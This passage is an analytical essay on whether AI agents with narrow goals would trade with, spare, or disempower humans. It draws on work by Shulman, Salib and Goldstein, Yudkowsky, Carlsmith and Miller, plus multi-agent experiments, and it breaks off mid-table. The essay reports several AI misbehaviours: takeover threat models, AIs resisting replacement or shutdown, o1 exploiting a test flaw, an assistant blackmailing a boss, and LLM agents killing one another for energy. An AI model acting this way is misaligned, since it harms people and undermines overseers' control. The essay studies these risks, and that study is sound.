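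Shulman suggests two precautions in case nobody can make robustly safe AIs. Developers could build systems whose demands can be satisfied with few resources, and humans could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. The first makes a large difference here, because a collector that wants only 30 stamps gains at most 30 from victory. The same 20 units therefore keep it peaceful until its chance of winning exceeds 20/30, or about 0.67.

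Paying an AI to stay peaceful leaves less for everyone else. Trade looks more promising, because both sides gain from it.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect the weaker side

Economists have reason to expect trade between unequal partners, because both can gain from it even if one is better at producing everything. Whether they gain depends on how much of one product each gives up to make another. Economists call this the principle of comparative advantage and credit it to David Ricardo.

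Suppose both collectors need machine parts and repairs, and one unit of energy yields the following:

| | Parts | or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 10 | 10 |
| Weak agent | 1 | 4 |

The strong agent gives up one part for every repair it does, while the weak agent gives up only a quarter of a part. They agree on a price of half a part per repair. The weak agent uses one unit of energy to do four repairs and receives two parts for them, instead of the one part it could have made itself. The strong agent uses the 0.4 units of energy that those repairs would have taken to make four parts, pays two of them to the weak agent and keeps the other two.

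So the strong agent gains two parts by trading over one unit of the weak agent's energy, but it could make ten if it seized that unit. Trade is better for it only if it would lose more than eight parts in seizing the unit. Negotiating a better rate would change this only slightly. At a quarter of a part per repair, the lowest rate the weak agent would accept, the strong agent gains three parts from trade, so trade is better if it would lose more than seven in seizing the unit.

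Ricardo's theorem correctly shows that trade yields gains over no trade when each side keeps what it has, but it does not show that the stronger side will respect the weaker side's holdings. With the seized unit, the strong agent can do the four repairs itself using 0.4 units, make six parts with the remaining 0.6, and keep the two parts it would have traded away.

Seizure becomes even more attractive over a long future if the power supply lasts. If the weak agent's power station produces one unit of energy a year, the strong agent gains two parts a year by trading and ten by seizing the station, and it has to fight only once. Over ten years, trade is better only if the fight uses up more than 80 parts.

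Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), makes the same objection with an example of two countries that produce hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of labour out of 26 and the less productive one five hours out of 50. He points out that the calculation assumes both countries' labour will continue to exist. When cars arrived, not every horse kept its job, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

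Even if the strong agent could seize the disputed resource without any losses, it can gain more from trade if the weak agent would get more out of the resource. Suppose the weak agent could use a unit of energy to do 24 repairs, which would save the strong agent 2.4 units, enough for 24 parts. After giving the weak agent 12 of those parts, the strong agent would be 12 parts better off, compared with ten from seizing the unit. This assumes that the strong agent couldn't copy the weak agent's repair skill or take over its repair machine.

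Salib and Goldstein mention a natural partnership of this kind, in which small "cleaner" fish swim safely into the mouths of predators to eat debris from their teeth. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* includes such mutually beneficial relationships among the possible outcomes between humans and advanced AI, and notes that they often arise between species that pose no threat to each other. But the cleaner fish's safety depends on the predator being unable to clean its own teeth, and an AI with enough skill and good robots might not need humans for any job.

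### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein think that trade with humans could remain worthwhile for AIs for a long time if the law allowed it. They are discussing roughly human-level AIs whose goals conflict with ours, like those in Goldstein's paper on war. Under present law, such an AI would be its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, so the AI has a reason to resist being replaced. Because governments would back the company, the AI also has a reason to disempower humans in general.

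In their model, humans and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

They propose solving the problem by giving AIs the right to make small, ordinary contracts, which courts can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine, for instance, in return for computing power to use as it liked. It would also need the right to own property, or its owner could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged it. They think a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't work, because it would benefit AIs at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it later. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

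Each exchange in the model is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized, so peaceful trade becomes the best outcome for both. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They think legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

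The arithmetic depends on two questionable assumptions. One is that the players hardly discount the future. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3,000. To exceed 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06 per cent. A discount that small might be realistic if the exchanges are very frequent.

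The model's other, more serious assumption is that the proceeds of an attack are a fixed sum, while the proceeds of trade keep growing. But a conqueror could keep using what it seized, like the agent that captured the power station, so the fair comparison is between a future of trade and a future of using everything alone.

Salib and Goldstein consider when humans would remain useful to an AI that was better at every task. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that has too few computer chips. Any chip it uses to control a maintenance robot can't be used to search for primes, so it might pay humans to look after its servers. Getting rid of humans would free no chips, because humans don't need chips to live. If the AI were short of energy instead, keeping humans alive would use up energy it needed to search for primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI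 would have strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

This distinction is right, but it gives little reassurance about the stamp collector. An agent short of chips can make more until it runs short of energy or matter. Salib and Goldstein expect powerful AIs to relieve such shortages, perhaps by building fusion reactors. That would help if an AI needed only a limited amount of energy, but a stamp collector with an unlimited goal would use the extra energy to make stamps and still want whatever the humans were using.

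Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. The people in both studies had similar abilities and could not replace one another with cheaper labour, so the studies provide little evidence about trade with a partner that could do all the work itself. Salib and Goldstein also describe the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent even though this stifled the country's trade. They use the case to show why traders need legal protection, and it also shows that being useful to the economy isn't enough to protect them.

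An AI with legal rights could grow rich, and might eventually become powerful enough to do without humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that can defeat humanity with little loss and has no use for human work. To keep AIs from becoming that powerful, they would make the rights conditional on an AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep broad areas of their activity private. They add that without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain, so at worst rights delay it. But a delay could be disastrous if humans might have won early on and would have no chance later. Their case is therefore weaker if a cautious AI might have kept the peace without rights.

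### Would a superintelligence spare a little sunlight?

If the weaker side can neither do harm nor offer anything useful, its survival depends on what the stronger agent wants. Some people hope that even a superintelligence that didn't care about humans would leave them alone, because the solar system is so large that it wouldn't need the Earth. Yudkowsky's essay argues against this. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). To let sunlight reach the Earth, it would have to leave a gap and give up about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's output.

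He compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will send the money. Even if he gave $77 to causes at random, his fortune would cover fewer than three billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. In the world of 100 units, the stamp collector would lose 0.000000045 units by leaving the gap. If it assigns no value to the people behind the gap, it does very slightly better by closing it. Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog* reports the same conclusion from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's region model.

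A reader in the online discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligences won't spare the sunlight if they don't care about us. The harder question is whether they would care at all. If a superintelligence would have to give up so little to spare us, even slight concern might be enough to make it do so. Yudkowsky's own figures support this. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so using few resources, and says that the argument depends almost entirely on whether it would want to.

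Whether slight concern suffices depends on its shape. Suppose the stamp collector counts humanity's survival as worth a thousandth of a stamp:

U = s + 0.001 if humanity survives

It leaves the gap, because 0.001 is far more than 0.000000045. Now suppose it counts each unit that humans have as worth a thousandth of a stamp:

U = s + 0.001 × h

where h is the number of units humans have. It closes the gap, because any unit is worth a thousand times more to it as a stamp. Both collectors care slightly about people, but only the first cares most about the small share that keeps them alive. Slight concern protects the weaker side if it has steeply diminishing returns, and may do nothing if it is linear.

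The stronger agent must also care about the right things. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile, so that omitting even one could ruin the future. For instance, a powerful agent that cared about pleasure but not about boredom might have people repeat one ideal experience for ever. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would approve of futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If an all-powerful agent had to share someone's values exactly to be safe, most humans might be unsafe for one another too. He thinks that many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, and he is wary of judging people or AIs by what they would do with absolute power. His argument suggests that relying on another agent's goodwill is risky even when its values are close to one's own.

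Sparing the Earth may also require giving up more than Yudkowsky's figure suggests. *On eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth. If a stamp collector wanted the Sun's matter as well as its light, leaving a gap in its solar collectors wouldn't be enough to spare the Earth. It would have to leave the Sun shining or replace it with artificial light. The 800 gigawatts needed to keep people alive would still be a tiny share of its energy, but preserving the Earth under its own Sun might mean giving up most of the material nearby.

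Yudkowsky's argument also requires that at least one superintelligence wants all the sunlight. An agent content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to take the Earth's share. He replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer program to retrieve a secret, but the program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret. This shows that the model persisted at an assigned task, but not that it wanted unlimited resources for itself. The reply about developers is stronger, because even if one superintelligence wanted little, the next might want more.

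### Would two collectors unite against humanity?

Panasenco thinks a second superintelligence would worsen humanity's chances, even though the two machines would have to worry about each other. Both have reason to fear humans, who might build more superintelligent rivals, so he expects them to agree quickly to destroy humanity before dividing the galaxy between them. The paperclip maximiser wouldn't create more rivals in this way, because the only AI it would ever build is a copy of itself.

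The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false: that humans could still build a dangerous rival, that destroying humans is the best way to prevent this, and that the two machines could trust each other while doing so.

Humans might lose the ability to build rivals without losing their lives. Building a superintelligence takes computers, electricity and organised work, and the two collectors could take control of these. Suppose humans hold 4 of the 100 units and the collectors hold 96. Left alone, humans have a 10 per cent chance of building a third collector that would take 30 units from the other two, an expected loss of 3. Watching humans closely enough to prevent this would use up 0.5 units, and a war against them would use up 1. The options are then worth the following to the two collectors together:

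- leave humans alone: −3
- watch them: −0.5
- destroy them and take their units: 4 − 1 = 3

The collectors choose war only because they want the 4 units. If humans held just 0.1 units, a war would leave the collectors 0.9 units worse off, so they would do better to watch the humans instead. The danger of new rivals gives the collectors a reason to control humans. They would need a further reason to kill them, such as wanting the humans' resources or finding them difficult to watch.

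Panasenco says that a maximiser would want to destroy humanity whatever the shape of its utility function. This is partly right, since a collector that wanted only 30 stamps might still see a new rival as a threat to them. But if it already had all it could use, it would gain nothing from taking humanity's 4 units, so it would be more likely to watch humanity than destroy it.

Panasenco thinks the maximiser should act as quickly as possible, but an early attack might fail, and by Shulman's reasoning cooperation is more attractive when victory is uncertain. If the collectors wait, however, humans have more time to build something else. Only an agent close to absolute power avoids this choice, because it can remove the threat at any time.

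The alliance may be difficult to form. Whichever collector does most of the fighting uses resources that it might later need against its partner, so each would prefer that the other fight. The weaker collector also has a reason to keep humans alive as allies. In the usual example, the bottle-cap collector would win a fight with probability 0.4, and Nash's rule gives it 42 units. If human help raised its chance to 0.5, the rule would give it 50. The bottle-cap collector would then gain by protecting humans as long as this used fewer than 8 units.

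The stamp collector could offer the bottle-cap collector 50 units to abandon the humans. But once the humans were gone, the bottle-cap collector's chance of winning would fall back to 0.4, and the stamp collector could renegotiate and press for 58. The bottle-cap collector might therefore refuse unless there was a way to make the offer binding. Its need for an ally protects humans only if they are strong enough to affect the odds between the two machines, and only while the machines remain separate. If the collectors merged into one agent, neither would need an ally against the other.

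## Whether trivial goals survive long competition

Most of the deals described so far bind two agents whose goals stay fixed unless they choose to change them. But in a world with thousands of collectors that can copy themselves, those that gather resources fastest leave the most copies, so agents whose goals help them grow may eventually control nearly everything. Two collectors could therefore keep every promise to each other and still be displaced by agents that want neither stamps nor caps.

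### How growth selects among collectors

Suppose that every unit a collector invests doubles each year while unclaimed material remains, but a unit made into a stamp produces nothing more. An eager collector turns a tenth of its holdings into stamps each year, while a patient one makes none. If both start with one unit, after ten years the patient collector has 1,024 units and the eager one has 357 units and about 45 stamps. The eager collector holds an eighth as much as the patient one after 20 years, and about 0.5 per cent as much after 50.

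The general argument has five steps:

1. Collectors differ in how much of their holdings they use for their terminal goals.
2. Whatever they turn into stamps or caps can't help them grow.
3. Those that make fewer stamps or caps therefore grow faster and produce more copies.
4. The copies behave like the originals, so this behaviour becomes more common.
5. Now and then a copying error or a deliberate change produces an agent that makes fewer still, and it outgrows the rest.

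This outcome can occur without anyone planning it or attacking anyone. A treaty that fixed each agent's share would prevent it, but an agent that grows stronger may gain by breaking the treaty. Suppose two collectors have divided 100 units equally. The stamp collector turns 30 of its units into stamps and keeps 20 as machinery, while the bottle-cap collector keeps all 50 as machinery. If the chance of winning a fight is proportional to machinery, the bottle-cap collector would win with probability 50/70, or about 0.71. Because it could melt down captured stamps, a fight that destroyed 20 units would leave it with about 57 units on average, more than the 50 it has under the treaty.

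### The collector that waits

The usual reply is that this kind of selection removes impatience without changing the goal. The patient collector is still a stamp collector, and it invests everything because it can then print 1,024 stamps after ten years, whereas the eager collector could have at most 402.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) calls this reply the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from an essay by Paul Christiano. His example is a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser. The utilitarian can copy everything the maximiser does until the end, when the maximiser makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes whatever utilitarians value. If so, neither goal puts its owner at a disadvantage.

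But the wait may be very long. While a collector's holdings double every year, it does better to wait as long as it values a stamp next year at more than half a stamp today. The same is true each following year, so it prints nothing until the free material runs out and growth stops. Even then, the first collector to turn its machinery into stamps becomes more vulnerable to its armed neighbours, as the treaty example showed. The agent can keep its goal this way, but it makes stamps only if the rivalry ends or the collectors agree to dismantle their machinery at the same pace.

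Carlsmith's main exception to the reply is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. A stamp collector wants that matter for stamps, so it must either burn it or arrive second. Two collectors in such a race would both gain from agreeing to slow down, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn resources.

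Whether locusts would win depends partly on physics. If burning a galaxy adds little speed, or if defenders in space can easily hold off attackers, slower collectors keep what they reach. Carlsmith often meets people who are sure that defence has the advantage, and their confidence surprises him.

He lists other ways that good values might handicap an agent, such as a refusal to lie or a need to protect frail human bodies. Most of these don't affect a stamp collector, which has no scruples and nobody to protect. In this respect an agent with a trivial goal competes better than one with humane goals. However, the collector has to make sure that its copies still want stamps, and an agent that doesn't care what its copies want saves that effort.

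### Giving up the goal to win allies

A collector may also weaken its own goal on purpose. The growing bottle-cap collector, for example, gained by adding a penalty for broken agreements to its utility function. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, considers what happens when many agents keep making such changes.

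In the model, each agent gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to influencing other agents, and the remaining 1 − p to its other goals. Every day it meets another agent at random and they play a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma. The two can reliably cooperate only by showing, through their utility functions, that each will cooperate if the other does. An agent with a higher p makes a better ally and so obtains more resources.

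Miller and colleagues argue that p approaches one under four conditions: many agents compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, all have the same technology, and they do not coordinate to limit the competition. Suppose there are 100 collectors and enough energy for 70, and the energy goes to those with the highest p. All start at 0.5. A collector that moves to 0.51 is safe until 70 others have matched or passed it, and then it has to go higher. Each increase makes sense even by the original goal, because a collector that gives stamps a weight of 0.01 may still make a few, while a dead one makes none. p stops rising just short of one. Seventy collectors survive, the same number as if all had stayed at 0.5, but they now give almost no weight to their original goals.

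An agreement to cap p would prevent this loss. If all 100 kept p at 0.3 and drew lots for the energy, 70 would still survive, and each would give 70 per cent of its weight to its original goal. But every collector would be tempted to cheat by going above 0.3. Cheating is harder than in many prisoner's dilemmas, because a change of goal wins allies only if others can see it, but an agent might reveal the change to one neighbour and hide it from the rest. Miller and colleagues do not settle whether the agents could enforce a cap.

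Economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic about humanity's own descendants. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he expects them to value mainly reproduction, and sees no escape except to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. This would take a strong civilisation-wide government, and would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also fears that a civilisation frozen like this would slowly rot. A cap on p is narrower, since it could leave agents free to change in other ways, but it too fails against newcomers who never agreed to it.

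A series of voluntary changes could even turn a goal into its opposite. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

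The agent could have protected itself by including a clause in the first change to forbid any later change that its original goal would count as a loss. Miller and colleagues expect agents to add such clauses, so they think the weight on paperclips would shrink but probably never reach zero. This fits poorly with their second condition, because if falling slightly behind is fatal and the clause is even a slight handicap, agents without it should replace those that have it.

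A world with only two collectors is far from meeting these conditions. Miller and colleagues predict only some changes of goal when an agent faces a few powerful rivals, and they see no reason for an agent's goals to change if it is strong enough to ignore how others treat it.

### When competition produces diversity

Severe competition can leave more than one kind of agent. Suppose agents meet in pairs and compete for 10 units of a resource. An aggressive agent takes all 10 from a passive one, two passive agents get 5 each, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 5 each. If a fifth of the population is aggressive, aggressive agents average 7 units per meeting and passive ones 4. If four-fifths are aggressive, the averages are −2 and 1. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the population settles at half aggressive and half passive. Miller and colleagues mention this kind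 of balance as one reason why surviving agents might not all have the same utility function.

Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, makes a broader case with plankton. They compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the others. Millidge gives several reasons:

- Further investment in any one ability usually brings diminishing returns.
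- Energy put into one ability isn't available for another, so organisms specialise.
- Each species creates opportunities, or niches, for others.
- When one species becomes common, others evolve to counter it, which helps rare species with different strategies. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Machines could diversify in the same ways. One might specialise in solar panels, another in weapons, and a third might live on the scrap the others leave. These machines would differ in how they get resources, but they could all still use those resources to survive and reproduce, as plankton of every shape do. A world could therefore contain thousands of kinds of machine without any that collect stamps. The stamp goal can last in a niche only if it doesn't handicap the agents that have it there. That might be the case if other agents paid well for work that stamp collectors happened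 to do best.

Millidge also argues that competition produced much of human morality, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. He expects this to happen only among agents that have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, ways to stop cheating, memories of past dealings and good communication. They also need limited computing power, so that they follow rules such as "do not steal" instead of calculating each time whether theft would benefit them.

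Equal power matters because an agent may be stronger than any one rival but not than all of them together. A collector with 30 units of power is stronger than each of seven others with 10, but the seven can unite against it. Single-minded collectors also gain less from trade. Millidge notes that an AI devoted to paperclips and another devoted to staplers would have far less to exchange than humans, who want many things at different times.

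Readers of the talk objected that machines might form coalitions that exclude humans, and that an agent which cooperates only because it benefits will betray its allies when it no longer does. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness. He claimed only that it can, and that it sometimes did in human evolution. For the two collectors, a long competition might therefore preserve habits of cooperation, since those help agents grow, but eliminate the goals that the cooperation once served, such as collecting stamps.

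### Possible goals and lasting goals

All of this is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that a highly intelligent stamp collector is possible. Whether one would win a competition, or keep its goal for long afterwards, depends on its environment. Miller and colleagues make a similar distinction. They dispute the strong thesis that each combination of intelligence and goal can occur in any environment, but not the weak thesis that each can occur in some environment.

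In 2026 the question caused a dispute on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that great intelligence doesn't imply kindness. The essay, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself rather than a "semantically thin" goal such as paperclips, because intelligence helps in every niche, while a trait like a claw helps in only one.

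The essay's main reason for doubting that trivial goals survive is that they take effort to maintain. A paperclip maximiser must keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it must reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that pursues power directly doesn't have to do this work. The essay accepts that a patient maximiser could do science and gather computing power "for now", but argues that survival also depends on whether a goal stays stable as the agent reflects on itself.

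The essay cites human history as evidence. Evolution gave people drives for status and exploration, which led them to develop category theory and build space rockets. This suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. It gives less support to the idea that goals converge on intelligence, since, as the essay acknowledges, people also use their intelligence to cook dinner, flirt and gamble.

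One commenter on the essay objected that ants thrive without much intelligence, so swarms of simple, fast-copying machines might defeat clever ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the universe, and that humans could change ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. Another commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so competition removes any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. On this view, the eventual winners might be like locusts, with just enough intelligence to spread. Defenders of the essay answered that intelligence has also let humans obtain more energy than any other animal, and that clever strategy would matter in a war. Both sides could be right at different stages, since intelligence is most useful while there are new resources to discover.

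Other readers thought the essay attacked a claim that nobody had made. They said that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and that competition obviously favours some goals over others. Another reader objected to the suggestion that a reflective agent would abandon a goal once it realised the goal was an accident of training. People know that evolution produced their values and still care about them, so an AI might do the same.

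*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats a single early victory as the hardest case. A stamp collector might need to win only once and could then prevent any rival from arising. The paper answers that permanent control is a difficult intellectual task, because the winner must still repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. That gives the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but not to stop wanting stamps. With no rivals left, it could keep a trivial goal even if doing so were wasteful.

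Before any such victory, how far a collector falls behind depends largely on how the effort of keeping its goal grows with its size. Suppose a stamp collector and its rival start with equal holdings and double them each year, but the collector must first set aside 1 per cent of its holdings to maintain its goal. After 25 years it has about 78 per cent as much as the rival, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent. If both instead start with one unit and the collector sets aside a fixed 0.01 units a year, it ends with about 98 per cent as much, however long growth lasts. Remembering what a stamp is seems closer to the fixed case, while checking that every copy of the collector still wants stamps takes more work as the number of copies grows.

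## What experiments with AI agents show

The arguments so far concern machines that each have one terminal goal and choose every action to serve it. Today's most capable AI agents run on large language models, which are trained first to continue text from billions of human documents and then, through feedback, to give answers people prefer. People disagree about whether such a system has a terminal goal, and the answer affects how much we can learn about the two collectors from its behaviour.

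### Do present systems resemble the collectors?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that a language model gets its goals from its users and does nothing between prompts. It has no body to keep alive, and its developers select it for usefulness, so he expects it to flatter people rather than compete with them for resources.

This is a fair description of a chatbot, but it doesn't distinguish language models from the stamp collector. Hay's device also got its goal from someone else, the hobbyist who built it, and its behavior didn't depend on where the goal came from. Two agents whose goals came from someone else can still conflict over energy while they are running.

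Suppose someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, and human tissue could in principle serve as raw material. A maximiser would consider using it. Heylighen thinks a language model never would, because it chooses each step by how plausible that step is, given what people have written about sensible and decent ways of doing things. The model has absorbed many partial values that conflict, and it doesn't combine them into a single number.

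But a plausible step can still be unethical, as in Heylighen's own example of an assistant that tries to save a user's job by searching for material with which to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with safeguards, but experiments in simulated businesses have given mixed results on whether they succeed.

Heylighen also argues that nobody could build a capable agent with a single utility function. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns, which makes about 4 × 10^88 sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10^2000 forms. No computer could evaluate them all. The real world is harder still. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, lightning and rust, and replacing wooden parts with metal ones to stop the termites would cause more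 rust. He concludes that an intelligent agent needs many values to judge what is relevant.

These numbers are another reason nobody can build Hay's device, but they don't rule out an agent with one goal that uses shortcuts. Chess programs aim only to win, and they beat the best human players while ignoring nearly all of those sequences. Heylighen accepts that shortcuts work in chess but doubts that they work for open-ended problems. However, language models have found shortcuts for such problems, and a stamp maximiser could in principle use a language model to suggest its plans.

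His account still fits present systems better than the idea of a pure maximiser does. A goal in a prompt is more like a job than a terminal goal, because the model brings other habits and values to it. Two language models, one told to collect stamps and the other bottle caps, would therefore be imperfect stand-ins for the collectors.

### How training can turn a means into an end

Training can also give an agent a goal that nobody chose. Developers often show people pairs of short clips or answers, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the choices. The agent then learns to maximize this reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that such choices are ambiguous. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell the difference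 may treat her instrumental goal as a terminal one.

An example with three states shows how badly this can go. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 and it can stay indefinitely. It can then move to a terminal state with a large reward, after which it has to return to the common state.

Suppose the owner of a trained stamp collector wants stamps, and the instrumental state is a paper mill. The agent waits 98 steps on average for access to the mill, spends one step making paper and one step printing stamps worth 1,000, and then has to wait again. A full cycle takes 100 steps and brings an average reward of

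(98 × 0 − 1 + 1,000)/100 = 9.99 per step

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 50 for the mill instead of −1. That 50 is a twentieth of the 1,000 it gives for the stamps. Repeating the cycle earns (50 + 1,000)/100 = 10.5 per step, but staying at the mill earns 50 per step. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to make paper forever and never print a stamp. Under the owner's actual reward, this policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

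The usual method of learning rewards can cause this kind of error. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends at the paper mill because stamps are about to follow. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip, so it assigns the reward to being at the mill. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the method has unlimited comparisons of single steps, it learns the *value* of each state, which includes the rewards to come, instead of the state's reward. In the stamp example, being at the mill is worth 979 more than waiting and having the stamps is worth 990 more, so the learned reward would be nearly as high for paper as for stamps.

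Something similar happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. In a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues discuss, the learned reward rose as the agent climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended both the game and the reward.

The problem arises when the agent can rarely return to the end but can stay with the means. In this example, an agent that could print stamps at every step wouldn't get stuck at the mill. Marklund and colleagues prove their result about slight errors only for the three-state case, and they expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends in less tidy ways.

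Such a mix-up could create a conflict between two collectors even if their intended goals were compatible. In the earlier example with 200 units of energy, they had nothing to fight over. If training had taught both to value energy for its own sake, each would want all 200 units. Marklund and colleagues also describe how an agent could come to value its own survival. If its owner wants it to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutting down, the agent may stay on to keep earning those rewards.

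### Apples and pears

Experiments on agents that compete for a resource go back at least to 2017, when Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained two small neural networks to play a game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*). The players move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a set time. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

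Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out of the game, then let the agents learn for 40 million steps. The agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful or a hit removed the rival only briefly. When the researchers matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones and recorded the scores, most of the settings that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

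Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired at rivals more often, because removing a rival helps only afterwards. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the far-sighted agents left each other alone. This depended on a limit to how fast an agent could collect, which a stamp collector that could build more machines wouldn't have.

Larger networks also fired more. In the press, *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (Morris, 2017) took this to mean that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another in pursuit of their goals". In Leibo and colleagues' second game, however, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and larger networks cooperated more. The researchers explain both results by how hard each behavior is to learn, since aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes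 more than hunting alone. So the experiments don't show that more capable agents are generally more aggressive.

The two apple gatherers had the same kind of goal. Each wanted apples for itself, like two stamp collectors with separate albums. They had no way to negotiate, and each learned as if the other were part of the environment. The game also gave them a weapon that was useful only for attacking each other. The experiment shows that scarcity can lead agents to attack even when the attack itself earns no reward, but it can't show whether agents able to talk would have found a better arrangement.

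The Apple-Pear game, from the following year, is closer to the case of stamps and bottle caps. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) introduced it to test a method for training cooperative agents. The blue agent gets 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the red agent gets the reverse. Suppose there are ten of each fruit and we ignore the effort of moving. If each agent takes only its favourite, both score 10. If both take whatever they find and end up with half of each kind, both score 7.5. If blue takes all the apples and half the pears while red takes only pears, blue scores 12.5 and red scores 5. Each agent can therefore score more by also taking the other's favourite, but both score less if both do this than if neither does.

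Here the agents' different goals make sharing more attractive, because each fruit is worth more to one agent than to the other. A stamp collector and a bottle-cap collector could gain in the same way by swapping paper for metal. But they would gain nothing by swapping energy, because a unit of it is equally useful to both.

### Language models short of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed language models in a simulated world where, as in the 100-unit example, everything runs on a single resource, in this case energy. Agents live on a 30 × 30 grid. Moving takes 2 units of energy, staying put takes 1, and an agent with too little energy dies. Agents can find energy, share it, send messages, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but gives the agents no goal.

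In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each in a world with no energy sources. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour would roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models, then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

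| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Shared, with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
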